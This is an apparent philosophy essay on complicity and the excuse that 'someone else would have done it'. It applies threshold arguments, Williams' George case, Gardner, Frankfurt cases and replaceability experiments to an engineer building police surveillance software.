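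Budolfson thinks that real supply chains also have slack, such as unsold meat that becomes dog food, and that this slack absorbs the effects of almost all individual decisions. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable. The chance that one decision tips the balance depends mainly on how far the expected total is from the tipping point, which people often know roughly.

Suppose a city council will cancel its whole surveillance contract if at least 500 residents object, and that cancelling would prevent 500 abusive searches. If exactly 500 object, the average is one search prevented per objector. A resident forecasts how many others will object, and the true number has about a two-in-three chance of falling within 50 of her forecast (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50). Her objection changes the outcome only if exactly 499 others object.

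| Forecast of other objections | Chance that hers decides it | Searches she prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 125 | 4 |
| 450 | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 1 in 890 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 1 in 345,000 | 0.0014 |
| 200 | 1 in 7 billion | 0.00000007 |

When the forecast is close to 500, one objection has more effect than the average of one search, and writing to the council is an excellent use of ten minutes. When the forecast is 300, one objection has almost no effect. So "one objection won't change anything" can be badly wrong in one city and nearly right in another, depending on the threshold and how many residents are likely to write. Slack can also come from the contract. If leaving it early would be very expensive, the council may not cancel even for 5,000 objections.

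The table also understates what a resident can do, because its figures are for a resident who acts alone. Suppose the forecast is 400 and she persuades 100 people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The chance of cancellation rises from about 2 per cent to about 50, and together they prevent 240 searches on average. That is 2.4 each, over four times the table's figure for one more objection. Parfit made a similar point about people who could do better as a group: if one of them could have persuaded the others, he ought to have done so.

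Objections that miss the threshold may still help later. Glover pointed out that votes for a small party can form what he called a spiral, in which a better result persuades more people to vote for it next time. If 350 people object this year and the local newspaper reports it, more may object when the contract next comes up. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can say exactly where such a spiral begins.

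Alastair Norcross, who used the threshold argument against eating meat before Kagan did, replied to the critics in 2020. He argued that they had failed to undermine his and Kagan's calculations, and that even quite different calculations could justify the same choice. Here, for example, a resident who expects 400 other objections prevents only about half a search, but preventing half an abusive search is still worth ten minutes. That reply doesn't help in the case in the last row of the table.

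Budolfson takes it as obvious that people should sometimes do their part even when the expected effect is tiny, and infers that consequentialism can't explain why. In another paper, he suggests that the reason against an act depends partly on how essential harm is to that act. If he is right, labelling faces for a tool that exists to identify strangers is harder to defend than labelling the road signs in the same photographs, even if neither label makes any measurable difference.

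### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky agrees with Budolfson that some contributions have no real chance of changing the outcome, but she thinks they can still help. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky, 2016) she gives the example of a Clinton supporter in that year's American election. The supporter doesn't expect her own vote to decide the result, but she thinks that voting does something towards getting Clinton elected. Nefsky believes the supporter is right, and that it is a mistake to assume an act can't make progress towards a result unless it makes the difference.

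Being part of the cause isn't enough to count as helping. In one of Nefsky's examples, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a ten-dollar bill, another has a five, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars. The quarter would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys only three bars, so the third person would be part of the group that bought the bars without helping the hikers.

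Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, states Nefsky's test as two conditions. An act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way, and might happen at least partly because enough people do. Asker's example of superfluous acts is passengers scooping water out of a sinking ship that infallible pumps will save just in time. The ship is safe whether or not they scoop, so no bucketful helps.

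In the city with a threshold of 500, a resident who expects 400 other objections meets both conditions. The contract might survive because too few people wrote, or end because enough did, so her objection can help even though it probably won't decide the outcome. But if a new state law will remove the cameras next month regardless, her objection cannot help, like a bucket of water on the ship with pumps. Nefsky's test also has an advantage over the sum when the resident cannot estimate her chances, because she only has to know that the result is still open.

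That is also its weakness, because with a forecast of 200, cancellation is still possible in principle, so the resident passes the test as easily as she would with a forecast of 450. Yet anyone with one free evening and two such councils to write to should choose the one with 450. Asker makes a related objection. Nefsky wants a moral reason that a minor inconvenience can't outweigh and that covers all the ordinary cases, such as voting and charity, and Asker argues that her account can't do both. The 2020 paper *What is the point of helping?* argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it isn't the one Nefsky describes.

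Nefsky's account is more useful for deciding whether a person has any reason to act than for deciding how strong that reason is. To judge how strong it is, a resident still needs something like the table. She could reasonably ignore a contest with almost no chance of success and spend the time on a close one or on finding the other 99 objectors.

Nefsky also doesn't think people must help on every occasion. She calls the duty imperfect, a term from Kant, which here means that a person has to do enough over time but can choose when. Driving a large car on one sunny Sunday needn't be wrong, but never cutting down would be. On this view, a resident who objected to the city's last two camera contracts may skip objecting to the third without doing wrong. The image labeller can turn down some face-search jobs and accept others, but he can't judge from a single label whether he has done enough,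 because no single label will ever seem to matter.

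## Asking whether an act can be wrong when someone else would do it

Suppose the engineer's manager is right about all the facts. If the engineer refuses to link plate records to face search, a colleague will finish the same feature in the same week, with the same safeguards, and officers will use it to follow the same people. In the earlier formula, *p* is 1 and both *D* and *Q* are 0. Whether she may build the feature then depends on premise 3, that an act is not wrong if it does not change the amount of harm.

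### The mugger and the guard

Three young men come across an old man on his own. One of them is set on robbing him, and nobody can talk him out of it, but one of his friends takes the wallet first. The old man loses exactly what he would have lost anyway, so by premise 3 the friend did nothing wrong. The philosopher Julian Baggini, who tells a similar story in *If I don't do it somebody else will* (Butterflies and Wheels), calls the idea that the friend is blameless "surely absurd".

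Baggini then gives the example of death camps. Almost any guard could truthfully have said that if he left, the camp would find another guard. Glover adds the examples of the hired killer and the police torturer, since there is always somebody willing to take those jobs. Organisations fill vacancies, so if premise 3 excused all these people, it would excuse nearly everyone who works for a criminal organisation, and it would excuse more people the better organised an atrocity was.

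These cases show that hardly anyone believes premise 3 as it stands. But the engineer's manager could reply that the mugger and the guard harm their victims themselves, while the engineer supplies software that somebody else may misuse. He could replace premise 3 with a narrower one that these cases don't refute, namely that supplying a tool is not wrong if the customer would have got the same tool elsewhere.

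### How consequentialists explain the mugger

Baggini thinks even consequentialism can't support the excuse, because an act with bad consequences is wrong, "period". He is mistaken about the usual form of the theory, which compares an act with the alternatives. If the old man is equally badly off whichever friend robs him, a consequentialist who looks only at his loss can't say either robbery was worse than the alternative. Glover, who defended consequentialism, admitted that the excuse is very hard to answer for anyone who decides by comparing results.

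Consequentialists therefore have to explain why the friend seems so clearly in the wrong. One explanation is that in real life it is rarely certain that someone else would commit the crime. The determined robber might have lost his nerve, or a police car might have come round the corner. People who condemn the friend may be reacting to ordinary robberies, in which holding back would have given the old man a chance of not being robbed.

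Glover relied more on side effects. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons makes such work a little more respectable among colleagues who value their opinion. If the scientist refuses on principle, the refusal may slightly change the moral climate, and they can campaign against the work without looking hypocritical. Someone who takes the job in order to do it badly has to keep lying about it, and may become less honest outside work too. Glover conceded that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might still do more good by accepting.

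Consequentialists can also condemn the mugger's character. The mugger wanted the money and didn't care about the old man, and a person like that will also rob people whom nobody else was about to rob. The lecture handouts for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggest a similar explanation for another case, in which two people may act equally wrongly but one deserves less blame because his motives are better.

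Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by whether the best general rules allow them, have another way to argue that the friend acted wrongly. If a rule against robbery made an exception for cases where someone else would have done it, every robber would claim the exception, so people are safer with a flat ban. Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, have to tell the old man that the robbery was not wrong, although a bad person committed it. Their view is consistent, but I doubt many victims would accept it.

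### George the chemist

The best-known case of a replaceable worker comes from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate between the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams. Williams was arguing against utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that measures results by people's happiness or welfare. He imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he declines, the job will certainly go to a rival with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

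George has a better reason to accept the job than the engineer has to build the tool, because his refusal would make things worse for his family and probably for the world. He is more like an engineer whose substitute would leave out the case-number prompt. Williams thought that utilitarians must say George should obviously take the job. He doubted that this was obvious, and many readers doubt that George should take it.

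His companion case is more extreme. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

Williams objected that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". If only results count, George is as responsible for the research his rival would do as for his own. Williams called this *negative responsibility* and thought it misdescribes what happens when somebody refuses. Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to shoot, but it wouldn't make him do it, and if the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. In the engineer's case, the manager talks as if the colleague will build the feature whatever she does. But the colleague can refuse too, and building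 it would be his own decision.

The MIT handout has a good reply. If we have the same duty to send money to a famine whether drought or government corruption caused it, we can't ignore a harm just because somebody else is causing it. Williams could accept that, since he supposed that Jim probably should shoot. He claimed only that our relation to other people's wrongs differs from our relation to our own.

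His other objection concerned integrity, by which he meant wholeness more than honesty. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one of the commitments he has built his life around. Under a utilitarian calculation, it is one satisfaction among many, and he should drop it once his rival's ambitions have tipped the balance. Williams called this demand "an attack on his integrity", because George would have to let a stranger's lack of scruples determine what he does with his own life.

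Williams thought it would not help utilitarians to count George's distress at doing the work among the consequences. If taking the job has the best results, the distress is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. He also found appeals to the example George would set unconvincing, because hardly anyone would notice what George did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against reading these cases as simple counterexamples. Williams objected to how utilitarians reach their answer and did not say that George should refuse, so the engineer can't quote him as proof that she must not build the feature. Integrity also depends on what a person cares about, so building the feature does not threaten the engineer's integrity if she has never minded surveillance. A colleague who has spent ten years looking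 for abducted children may feel that refusing would betray everything he has worked for. Williams helps the engineer mainly by denying that the manager's calculation is enough to settle what she should do.

### "But not through me"

*Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) begins with a line from the Nobel lecture of Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident and novelist. Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, courageous person can refuse to take part in the lie. The lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". The engineer might likewise say that officers will soon be able to identify every driver, but not with her code.

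Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle and thought it puts a person's own purity first. If Jim refuses to shoot, he avoids killing anyone himself, but nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover compared this attitude with a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. God remembers that she once gave a beggar an onion, and her guardian angel holds out the onion and starts to pull her to paradise. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, not theirs. The onion breaks and she falls back into the lake.

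Glover also doubted the principle's assumption that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. He thought that people accept the principle because they admire those who live by it, and so confuse judging a person with judging a decision. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we could admire his horror of killing and still think it had led him to the wrong decision. But Glover would think of the onion if Jim explained that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

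Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, that a charge of self-indulgence is about motive. A man may do something reckless because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan, and only the second motive is self-indulgent. The words "not through me" are compatible with either kind of motive, since a person may say them out of pride or fear of contamination, or out of horror at what the act would do to someone else. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent too, for example if he abandons a dependant because he enjoys seeing himself as a benefactor of humanity.

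By this test, the engineer should ask herself whether she is thinking about the people in the camera images or about what sort of person she will appear to be. Williams admitted that this is hard to tell, even in one's own case. He treated a large personal sacrifice as some evidence against self-indulgence, so an engineer who gives up a bonus is less open to the charge than one who risks nothing. Announcing her refusal publicly is poor evidence either way, because she might do it out of vanity or in the hope that a colleague will join her.

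Williams also questioned Glover's way of judging acts separately from the people who do them. If we are glad that some people have a deep horror of harming others, and Jim refuses because he is such a person, it is not clear what we add by saying that he did the wrong thing. We would not want to bring people up so that they never made this "mistake". I think Glover can still say that good traits sometimes lead people to act wrongly, as loyalty does when it makes someone lie to protect a violent friend.

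Glover's main charge, however, applies only when a refusal leaves other people worse off. If the colleague would build an identical feature in the same week, the engineer's refusal leaves no one worse off except herself. A manager who tells her that refusing would change nothing can't also accuse her of protecting her conscience at the expense of the people in the database.

### Taking part and causing

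According to the narrower version of premise 3, supplying a tool is not wrong if the customer would have got it elsewhere. To test this, we need to know what makes someone complicit in a wrong, and in particular whether they have to make a difference to the outcome.

In his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crewman had much effect on the destruction, though each joined in bombing the city. On this view, the engineer is accountable for what her team sets out to do, even if a colleague was ready to replace her. It is less clear that she is accountable for an officer's stalking, because the team never set out to help with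 that.

Gardner thinks Kutz gives up on causation too quickly. He finds it puzzling that a wrong could come into the world "through" someone who contributed nothing to it. In his account, a *principal* commits the wrong, and an *accomplice* contributes causally to the principal's committing it. If a man hires a killer, the killer is the principal and the man who hired him is an accomplice, although both helped to cause the death.

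The two views differ when someone's help turns out to be useless. Suppose the engineer writes the feature, but the company scraps her code and ships a colleague's version. If nothing she did contributed to that version, Gardner would call her work a failed attempt at assistance, which may still be wrong but isn't complicity. Kutz could say that she took part in the project anyway. If her code ships and an officer uses it, both can count her as taking part in what the software was built to do. Under either account, she isn't automatically excused because someone else would have written the feature.

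Replaceable helpers still create a difficulty for Gardner. Suppose a burglar uses borrowed tools but could have got in without them. The lender contributed to the burglary but did not cause an additional one. Gardner accepts that a general rule against helping burglars is justified by the risk that the help will make the difference between a burglary and no burglary. He also wants an explanation that covers cases where the help was certainly unnecessary.

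His explanation starts from the arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell, somebody else will. The dealer adds his own deals to the world and prevents the ones his competitors would have made. Gardner argues that the dealer can't treat these as cancelling out, because he has to answer for his own deals in a way he doesn't for theirs. He can cite their deals to justify his own only if he deals in order to prevent theirs. Most arms dealers can't claim this motive, because they sell for the money and think of their competitors only when criticised.

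For example, suppose the engineer's substitute would leave out the case-number prompt. If she builds the feature to keep the prompt in, she can cite the worse version in her defence. She can't do so if she builds it for the bonus and learns a month later that her substitute would have left the prompt out, even though drivers benefit just as much. If the substitute's version would be identical to hers, she isn't preventing anything and has no such defence.

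Consequentialists will find it strange that her motive affects whether the act was justified. Gardner answers that justifying an act means showing that one did it for a good enough reason, and a reason that played no part in the decision can't do that. A critic might still suspect him of reviving Solzhenitsyn's special concern with avoiding one's own wrongs. Gardner denies this, and is inclined to think that everyone should care as much about preventing other people's wrongs as about avoiding their own. But only I can keep my promise, even if everyone has reason to help me keep it, and only the engineer can answer for what she writes. This argument is convincing about who owes an explanation, but less so as a proof that "nobody ended up worse off" is a bad justification, and an act consequentialist will still think it is a good one.

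### The engineer, the investor and the police buyer

Complicity comes in degrees. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin proposed a scale in 2013, and Reagle (2018), in *Digital complicity*, applies it to technology, including face recognition. At one end are people who did nothing to cause a wrong but have an unsavoury connection to it, such as those who forgive it afterwards. Further along are contributors, who help to cause the wrong without committing it. At the far end are *co-principals*, who plan the wrong or carry out part of it themselves.

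Reagle places three technical workers on the scale. A researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses, but isn't blameworthy if she had no reason to foresee them. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her is a collaborator, which is a kind of contributor. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that a regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

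Lepora and Goodin also express a contributor's blameworthiness as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. Nobody has units for measuring these factors, but the formula shows which of them an excuse affects. Replaceability affects only the contribution. A contribution is *essential* if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and *potentially essential* if it would have been necessary in some of the ways events might have gone. The engineer's work is only potentially essential, because the colleague might have fallen ill or refused. Her contribution is therefore smaller than an irreplaceable person's, but more than zero. If she also hoped that officers would harass certain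 drivers, replaceability would not reduce the second half of the sum.

Reagle notes that one person can have different roles in different harms. When an officer uses the feature to stalk his former wife, the engineer is a contributor who doesn't share his plan. But some people think it is wrong in itself for a department to identify every passing driver. If they are right, the engineer is much closer to being a co-principal, because identifying drivers is what the feature is for. If she also visits the department to set it up, she is doing much the same as Reagle's consultants.

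Investors are usually further from both harms. An early investor, such as Scalzo at Clearview, supplies money that a company may need before it has a product, and wants the product to sell. Someone who later buys shares from another shareholder gives the company no money and may not contribute to the harms at all. Gardner accepts that it can be wrong to profit from someone else's wrong after the fact, but he distinguishes this from helping to bring it about.

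The police chief who signs the contract is a co-principal in naming the drivers, since the department does it on the chief's orders. The chief also contributes to the stalking by having given the officer access, and contributes more if nobody in the department checks the searches. The buyer is also the hardest of the three to replace. If one engineer refuses, another can write the feature for the same departments, but if a city refuses to buy it, another city's purchase doesn't put names to drivers on the first city's streets, though a county sheriff or state agency sometimes could. The "cat is out of the bag" argument is therefore weakest when a vendor makes it to a city council.

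### The arms trade

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that Britain could close its defence industry, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Glover had discussed the same defence of British arms sales to South Africa in the 1970s. The arms trade is the closest precedent for surveillance technology, because in both industries companies compete to supply governments and most of the harm depends on how the customer uses the product.

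Baggini compares the excuse to a magician's misdirection. He thinks the real issue is whether selling the arms is justifiable in itself. If it is, Britain doesn't need to mention its competitors, and if it isn't, mentioning them won't help. This is a little too simple, because a government might sell a few defensive weapons to keep out a seller who would supply worse ones. Gardner's condition allows for that. But Blair said only that another supplier would step in, not that it would do more harm.

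Reagle is suspicious of the technology companies' version of the argument, "if not us, someone else". He finds it distasteful from people who are plainly out to win, and points out that it assumes a company must either grow at all costs or fail. Facebook, his main example, could have grown more carefully. Even if a company did choose the lesser evil, he agrees with Lepora and Goodin that it still did something evil.

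Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) considers weapon designers, who are closer to the engineer's position than dealers are. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union. Sixty years later he told *The Times* that he was distressed when people used the rifle to kill peaceful civilians. Forge argues that a weapons researcher mainly produces a design, which other people can use long after the original purpose has gone. Kalashnikov's good intentions gave him no control over who would copy the rifle.

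Leo Szilard's story also shows the risk of reasoning that "someone else would do it". Szilard, a physicist, pressed for research into an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. His fear was reasonable given what he knew, but by the time the Americans were close to having bombs to use, it was clear that Germany was not building one. By then Szilard could no longer stop the project. He and other scientists asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored them and bombed two Japanese cities.

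Forge also rejects the idea that some weapons are safe to work on because they are purely defensive. A missile shield can protect a country from attack, but it can also protect an attacker from retaliation. Under what he calls the *means principle*, people act wrongly if they knowingly equip others to do unjustified harm. The principle makes no exception for weapons that another laboratory would have designed anyway.

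The principle is harder to apply to the engineer. Forge can say that the whole point of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things, but the engineer's feature is meant to identify drivers, some of whom will be kidnappers. She knows that it will provide the means for unjustified harm as well as justified searches. Read strictly, the principle would rule out most useful tools, including cars. On a more plausible reading, whether it is wrong to build the feature would depend on how much of the harm is unjustified and whether she could design the feature to prevent that harm.

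Defenders of the arms industry make a similar point about weapons. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, by the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, stresses the industry's role in security and argues that its ethical rules are not absolutely binding. Forge would make an exception to a ban on weapons research when a country faces an immediate threat of aggression. He suggests that researchers should jointly own the patents and license their work only until the threat has passed. He expects readers to call this utopian.

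It is less utopian for surveillance software, because much of it runs on the vendor's servers. The engineer's company could license the feature to a missing-children unit for six months and then switch it off, which no one can do with a rifle design. But this also involves the company more deeply. A software vendor keeps processing searches every day, including the unlawful ones, while an arms dealer can deliver a crate and never see the customer again.

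### Which theories let the excuse through

The table shows how each view treats the excuse that someone else would have built the feature.

| View | Does it excuse the engineer? |
|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Yes, if refusing really would make no difference, side effects included |
| Rule consequentialism | Only if a general rule allowing the excuse would do more good than a rule against it |
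| Williams | Not by itself, because her own commitments also matter |
| Solzhenitsyn | No |
| Kutz | No, if she intentionally takes part |
| Gardner | Only if she builds the feature in order to prevent something worse |
| Lepora and Goodin | No, but it reduces her contribution |
| Forge | No, unless the harm is justified |

Only under act consequentialism does the excuse work in the form the manager gave it. Many philosophers hold that view, and the mugger example doesn't refute it, since they can accept the odd conclusion about him. But if refusing would change nothing, act consequentialism permits refusing too. Refusing would then be permissible on every view in the table, while building would be wrong on several of them. So if the manager is right that the engineer makes no difference, an engineer who isn't sure which theory is right has a reason to refuse.

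That reasoning holds only if refusing does no harm. If she would lose her job and her children would suffer, as George's might, then an act consequentialist has to count that and may tell her to build. The same is true if her substitute would leave out the case-number prompt. But then refusing makes a difference, and her defence is that building is the lesser evil. She would have to say what she is preventing, how likely it is, and whether that is really why she took the work. The manager told her only that somebody else would build it.

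## Deciding how much blame remains

Suppose the engineer was wrong to build the feature that links license plate records to face search, and an officer has used it to stalk his former wife. She wants to know how much she can blame the engineer. Whether a colleague would have built the same feature may matter here too, but not in the same way as it matters to whether building it was wrong.

For a consequentialist, a colleague's readiness to build the feature affects whether the engineer was wrong to build it, even if she knew nothing about it. Blame depends more on what she knew, what she wanted and how free she was to say no. Suppose a colleague was ready to take over and the engineer never suspected it. Her refusal would have protected nobody, but she was still willing to give officers the feature in return for a bonus. Suppose instead that her manager lied and convinced her that a colleague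 had already agreed to do the work. Her refusal would have stopped the feature, but the lie gives her some excuse.

### Jones and Black

People who want to escape blame often say they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch because a bully makes him. Most people stop blaming Kurt once they hear about the bully. Cases like his support the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers of very different schools took the principle for granted until Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that it is false.

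Frankfurt imagined a man called Jones who decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts out of fear alone, Frankfurt excuses him. But if Jones would have given in to the threat, yet acts only on the decision he had already made, Frankfurt considers him as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

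A critic can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in with hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done anything else, but everything happened as it would have without Black, so it would be strange to excuse Jones because Black was there.

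Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses people only when it explains why they acted. Under his replacement principle, a person is not responsible for something he did "only because he could not have done otherwise". The word "only" matters because someone with no alternative may also have badly wanted to act as he did. Frankfurt called it disingenuous to plead that an act was unavoidable while knowing that this was not the reason for it.

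The engineer's excuse is weaker than Jones's. Black would have made Jones act, but nobody will take control of the engineer's brain if she refuses. At most, she can't prevent the feature from existing. Frankfurt's test still applies to her. If she took the work for the bonus and didn't think about her colleague until a journalist called, the colleague's readiness to do it played no part in what she did.

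Philosophers still argue about these cases. Neil Levy argued in 2008 that Black's mere presence deprives Jones of abilities that responsibility requires, an argument Cova discusses in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*. If Levy is right, we can't just assume that Jones is responsible. But this would hardly help the engineer, since a willing colleague at the next desk doesn't take away any of her abilities.

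### The mayor and the missile

The engineer could have refused, so she needs to know whether people are responsible for a result they couldn't have prevented. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) answered that it depends on the case, and they contrasted two examples.

In a case called Assassin, Sam plans to murder the mayor. His friend Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam will waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that will make Sam shoot if he hesitates. Sam doesn't hesitate, and the device does nothing. The mayor was going to die whatever Sam decided, but Sam is plainly responsible for the death.

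In Missile, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it from hitting the city, but she deflects it to a less crowded district. She is responsible for which district the missile hit, but not for the fact that it hit Washington.

Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the result, so something else must separate them. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for a result only if they decided in a way that could have responded to reasons and the result depended on what they did. Sam and Joan both meet the first condition. To test the second, we imagine that the person acted differently and that any backup that never came into play still stayed out. If Sam had not pulled the trigger and Jack's device had stayed off, the mayor would have lived. If Joan had done nothing, the missile would still have hit Washington, because it was already in the air.

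The engineer's colleague is like Jack's device, because he would have built the feature if she had refused. If we leave him out and imagine that she refused, the feature doesn't exist, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account she is responsible for officers being able to put names to drivers, as Sam is for the mayor's death. She would be more like Joan if the department had already bought a rival's version and she only decided whether the name appeared beside the plate or in a separate window. "The cat is out of the bag" would fit that case, where the missile is already in the air, but the manager has told her only that someone else would build the feature.

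A third case, Joint Assassins, covers harms with two actual causes. It resembles Parfit's case of the two gunmen, with Charlie and Betty as the killers and the president as the victim. If Betty's shot excused Charlie, then Charlie's would excuse Betty, and nobody would be responsible for the murder. The same reasoning applies to the engineer's team. If each of ten people who could write the feature could cite the other nine as an excuse, nobody would be responsible for it, whoever wrote it.

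*Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided* (Swenson 2019) defends the opposite view about results. In its main example, John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have killed him before he reached the child. Swenson thinks John isn't responsible for the child's death, because he couldn't have prevented it, but that he deserves exactly as much blame as a lazy bather on a beach without sharks.

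Swenson explains this by separating how much blame people deserve from how many things they deserve it for. Bad luck in how things turn out, or a backup they don't know about, can reduce the number of things they are to blame for without reducing how much blame they deserve. In another of his cases, Alissa breaks a window that Emily would have broken anyway. Alissa isn't to blame for the fact that the window is broken, but she is to blame for breaking it, and just as much as if Emily hadn't been there. If the engineer hadn't known about her colleague, then on Swenson's view she could deny responsibility for the feature's existence but would be just as blameworthy. So his dispute with Fischer and Ravizza matters much less to the officer's former wife than to philosophers.

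### Knowing about the backup

Sam, John and Alissa don't know about their backups, but the engineer does, because her manager told her. In *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, Levy (2002) accepts that inevitability generally doesn't excuse people as long as the backup stays idle. But he argues that people who know about the backup, and what it would do if they held back, might be excused even though they act of their own free will.

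Suppose a man at a dam knows that an automatic timer will open the gates at noon and flood a farmer's field, and that he can't override it. At noon he opens them by hand. He freely released the water that flooded the field, but few people would blame him much for it. Since he knew the field would flood anyway, opening the gates doesn't show that he was willing to flood it, as it would if he hadn't known about the timer.

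Fischer and Ravizza allow a similar but narrower exception. On their account, people aren't responsible for a result if they brought it about *solely* because they believed they couldn't prevent it. That condition is very hard to meet, because believing that refusal is pointless doesn't give the engineer a reason to build the tool. She will also have acted for some other reason, such as her salary.

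Someone who cites inevitability could fit Levy's exception, but most builders probably don't. The man at the dam knew exactly what would open the gates and when. A builder who says that "somebody" would have made the tool usually has no particular person in mind, and a colleague, unlike a timer, may refuse. An engineer who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would build the feature doesn't know that it is coming. If she builds it, she accepts a one in ten chance that people lose privacy only because of her work.

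It would also help to know whether she would have built the feature if nobody else could. If so, she was willing to bring about the harm herself, and knowing about the colleague made no more difference to her choice than Black does. Some builders more or less admit to being willing. Nadeem Khan of VIDIZMO says that face recognition is coming, but he also thinks Flock is wrong to do without it, so he evidently wants it to come. The engineer comes closest to Levy's exception if she would have refused had it been up to her, but gave up because she had good evidence that a named colleague was about to start. Even then, her excuse covers only the feature that would have existed anyway, not anything she added, such as a faster search or an earlier release.

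Her manager can't use the exception where the colleague is concerned, because he would be the one giving the colleague the work, which is Black's role in her story. He can still argue that a competitor would have built the feature, but he would need evidence about that competitor.

### How people judge replaceable workers

Most people seem to hold someone less responsible when others could have stepped in. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested this in *If not me, then who* with stories about a village that builds ships. Each ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. In a typical scene, one of each helped build the ship, and the village had three other carpenters, three other blacksmiths and only one other tailor. Participants rated how responsible each helper was for the ship on a scale from 0 to 100.

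The researchers' *counterfactual replacement model* starts by imagining that the carpenter had said no. The villagers would then have asked the other carpenters one by one. If the chances that each of them would have said yes are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If three other carpenters would each agree one time in four, replaceability is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. If each would agree three times in four, it is about 0.98. The model predicts that a helper's responsibility falls as replaceability rises.

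Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments. In each, half the participants judged craftspeople and the other half judged machine gears, which other gears could replace. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Craftspeople | Gears |
|---|---|---|---|
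| Number of possible replacements, from 0 to 3 | 100 people online | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Number of replacements, from 0 to 4, and how likely each was to be available | 100 people online | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| The same, with 0 to 3 replacements, and how likely the actual helper had been to be available | 100 Stanford undergraduates | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the experiment that varied only the number of replacements, responsibility fell most between having no replacement and having one. Each further replacement mattered less, as the formula implies. When the researchers also varied availability, participants considered it as well as the number of replacements. On average, they rated the responsibility of a craftsperson with four busy replacements at 69.5, and that of one whose four replacements were mostly free at 63.3. For the last experiment, the researchers had to add a term for the helper's own availability.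 Helpers who had been more likely to be available got somewhat more responsibility, though the effect was clear only for gears.

These correlations are high partly because they compare averages, and partly because the researchers chose the chances of a replacement saying yes so that the model's predictions matched the ratings as closely as possible. Individuals varied a good deal more. In the first experiment, the model best fit the judgments of 32 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. A simpler rule, that everyone who helped is equally responsible, better fit the other 18.

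The effect was also modest. By the model's estimates for that experiment, an irreplaceable craftsperson would get about 88 out of 100, and one who would certainly have been replaced would still get about 60. Ordinary people would probably still assign some blame to a person who argues that "someone else would have done it."

The stories were also all about success, and nobody in the village did anything wrong. Wu and Gerstenberg set out to measure who caused a result, not intentions or character, which matter a great deal to moral blame. They expect the same pattern for bad results and cite a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Traders could tell themselves that someone else would make the deal, but they could also see other people dealing, which might have made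 it feel normal.

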